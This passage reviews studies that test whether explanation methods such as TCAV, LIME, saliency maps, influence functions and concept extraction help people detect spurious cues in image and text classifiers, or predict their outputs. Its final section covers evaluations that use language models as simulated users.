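Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks that could learn to classify a photograph from either the image or a caption written on it. They captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on data with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, every photograph of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. With 30% noise, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct one in three out of ten photographs.

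The researchers tested each network on photographs without captions to find out which cue it used. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network relied on the image. They then computed TCAV scores for an image concept and a caption concept in each class. The image examples were photographs of the class, and the caption examples were pictures in which every pixel outside the caption had been shuffled.

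For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, and the TCAV scores reflected this. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became noisier, and so did the TCAV score for the image. This is better evidence than a score that merely matches common sense, because the right answer varied between networks.

The right answer is still approximate, because a network that can use either cue will do well without captions but might follow the caption when it conflicts with the image. Showing the network a cab captioned "cucumber" would test that directly. Kim and colleagues also knew the two candidate cues when they chose the concepts, so the experiment tests whether TCAV can weigh suspected cues, not whether it can reveal an unsuspected one.

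They then asked 50 people on Mechanical Turk to answer the same question from saliency maps. Each person did six tasks for one network, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of map, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image). In each task, the person looked at four photographs with their maps, rated the importance of the image and of the caption from 1 to 10, and rated their own confidence.

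People identified the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were roughly as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right cue, the other kind did not.

This result doesn't show that people would do better with TCAV, because they never saw the TCAV scores. With two bars labelled "image" and "caption", they would mostly have had to read a chart. The result also doesn't show that LIME would fail, since LIME could treat the caption as one patch and give it a single weight. A fair test would give one group that weight and another group the TCAV scores.

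### Cues that nobody has named

People often don't know what fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using four gradient-based heat maps, TCAV and influence functions. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on the model's loss for a test image. The study did not include LIME, though it cites the husky study as a reason for the common belief that explanations reveal such faults.

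The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. To make some networks faulty, they added a cue to the training images of one class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They confirmed each fault by adding the cue to images the network had put in other classes. A network counted as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for each of the cues.

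They compared heat maps with a similarity index on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and more than 0.75 is high. These are the ranges over the four kinds of map for bone age:

| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of an image with the cue, and a map that marks only the cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and normal networks' maps of images without the cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
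| Faulty and normal networks' maps of images with the cue | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

When the user had an X-ray with the tag, the faulty network's map marked it fairly well. The stripes gave similar results, but the maps mostly missed the blur. There were also false alarms, in which the normal network's maps often marked the tag even though it hardly affected that network's output. Guided backpropagation, the method whose maps marked the tag best, was also among the most prone to false alarms.

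The second row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps for images without the cue don't alert a user to the fault, although for three of the four methods the two networks' maps were only weakly similar. A user with only one network has no normal one to compare it with, and a difference between the maps might not point to the tag, since the tag isn't in the picture.

In the bone-age test of TCAV, the ordinary concepts were six regions of the hand that a radiologist would inspect. When Adebayo and colleagues also tested the cue itself as a concept, TCAV detected the networks' reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. When they looked only at the ordinary concepts, TCAV's scores for faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly for any cue. They judged TCAV less prone to false alarms than the heat maps.

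Influence functions responded to all three cues. If the test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images for a faulty network contained it too. But the user has to choose such a test image and notice what the training images share. A common quality measure, the share of top-ranked images from the right class, also rose for faulty networks, because the images with the cue all belonged to one class. A user who relied on that measure would judge the faulty network more favorably.

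Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible misleading cues but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
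|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores gave the faulty classifier a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works without prior knowledge of the cue. Their results are a little more encouraging, because SmoothGrad and TCAV made people somewhat more cautious about the faulty classifier even without a warning. Both methods lowered its rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal classifier's rating at 4. But a rating of 3 would not necessarily stop anyone from deploying the faulty classifier.

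### Where the fault is and whether anyone suspects it

LIME has an advantage when a model wrongly relies on one part of the input and nobody suspects it. It gives a weight to every patch or word, so the students in the husky study could find the snow, whereas a TCAV user would have had to think of testing "snow".

LIME can reveal that a model relies on a cue only if the user looks at an input that contains the cue. If the cue is a tag on 2% of a hospital's X-rays, someone who reads 20 randomly chosen explanations has a 33% chance of seeing a tagged X-ray, and someone who reads 100 has an 87% chance. Submodular pick, LIME's method for choosing which explanations to show, may help with text, but not with image patches.

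Automatic concept extraction could also reveal an unsuspected cue if the method can isolate it. Adebayo and colleagues found that ACE's segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of cases and did not work for stripes or blur. That rate may still be enough to find the tag. ACE usually uses 50 photographs of a class, so it would isolate the tag in about a dozen, and those tags could form a cluster if their activations were similar.

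Once a user suspects that the model relies on a local cue, such as a tag on an X-ray, TCAV becomes more useful, because it gives one score for the whole class and the user doesn't have to judge image after image. The user could also paste the tag onto other X-rays and run the model on them.

Faults that spread over the whole input are harder to find with either approach. LIME would probably miss the blurred background, since its default fill hardly changes a patch that is already blurred. A CAV can in principle represent a property of the whole picture, but TCAV missed the blur even when Adebayo and colleagues tested for it. The blur did show up in the check they used to confirm that their networks were faulty. Blurring the backgrounds of other images and counting how many predictions change takes only query access, so this test is more direct than either kind of explanation when the suspected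 cue is easy to add.

### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model's faults should be able to predict its mistakes. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether LIME helps people do this for two models. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

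In the first kind of test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the second kind, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted its output on an altered version of the input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students could not do well by always giving the correct label.

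With the table, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points from an average of about 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 8.83. With the reviews, it raised accuracy by 0.99 points, plus or minus 9.58, so the true effect could have been a sizeable gain or loss. Hase and Bansal also tested four other methods, none of them based on named concepts. None of the four gave a significant gain on either dataset.

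The positive result is somewhat uncertain because the study tested ten combinations of method and dataset. If nothing worked and the tests were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one reaching the usual significance threshold by luck. LIME's *p*-value of 0.014 would not be significant after a strict correction for ten tests. Students also had a second look at the examples, so some of the gain could be practice. Practice is unlikely to explain all of it, since the other four methods raised accuracy on the tabular data by only about 3 points on average.

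One film review shows how LIME can fail on text. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME listed five words with weights below 0.04 in size, while the surrogate's intercept was 0.91. An altered version of the review replaced three of those words, and the model rated it negative. Readers could not have predicted this from such small weights, because LIME had measured the effect of deleting the words, not replacing them.

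In Hase and Bansal's study, students on both datasets gave LIME some of the highest ratings for showing why the model made its predictions. But across all the methods, the study found no evidence that students predicted the model's output more accurately when they rated the explanations higher. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether explanations help people predict what a model will do.

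*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the test on tabular data with a trained program in place of the students. After 16 training examples, the program was right 94.2% of the time with LIME, 89.2% with Anchors and 82.3% with no explanation. The students' accuracies followed the same order, at 81.9%, 75.8% and 70.7%. But the program also received the explanation of each input it was tested on, and LIME's weights for an input reveal much about the model's output. Hase and Bansal had withheld those explanations in the students' first kind of test for this reason.

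### LIME and concepts with the same simulated users

With language models, researchers can run such tests on a much larger scale. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a description of a classification task, concept explanations and examples of a classifier's outputs, then asked it to predict the classifier's outputs on new texts. They ran 24,560 combinations of settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which CRAFT also uses, ranked best among the concept methods, but the study did not include LIME.

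In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave the same simulated users either concepts from a sparse autoencoder, word weights from LIME, or written reasons from a small language model. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulated user, concepts and LIME both gave significant gains over matching prompts without explanations, but the gains were small compared with the variation between settings. Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 gave similar results, with the clearest improvements from concepts. With Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern reversed.

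The slight advantage for concepts may have arisen because every concept prompt described the concepts that mattered for each class, while the LIME prompt explained only individual examples. Some concept prompts also explained individual examples. Adding a summary of the most important words for each class to the LIME prompt would make the comparison fairer.

A larger problem is that the simulated users seem to have made little use of any explanation. On several datasets, they predicted the classifier's output more than 70% of the time when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. The classifier was wrong on half the test texts, so giving the correct label every time would score 50%. To reach 70%, a simulated user must also match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, which it presumably does because it finds the same texts confusing. On IMDB film reviews, the simulated users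 gave the correct label almost every time, whatever explanation they had, so they predicted almost none of the classifier's errors, which someone looking for faults needs to know about.

The content of the explanation also made surprisingly little difference. In one test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described a concept for "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another offered "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. The average score was 0.712 with both methods. Explanations helped most when the labels, such as "anger" and "annoyance", were so easy to confuse that the simulated users could not solve the task on their own.

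Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only revealed the hidden name, for example by linking "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon". It beat every real concept method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and testing simulated users on more of the classifier's errors, which would also make these tests more like a search for faults.
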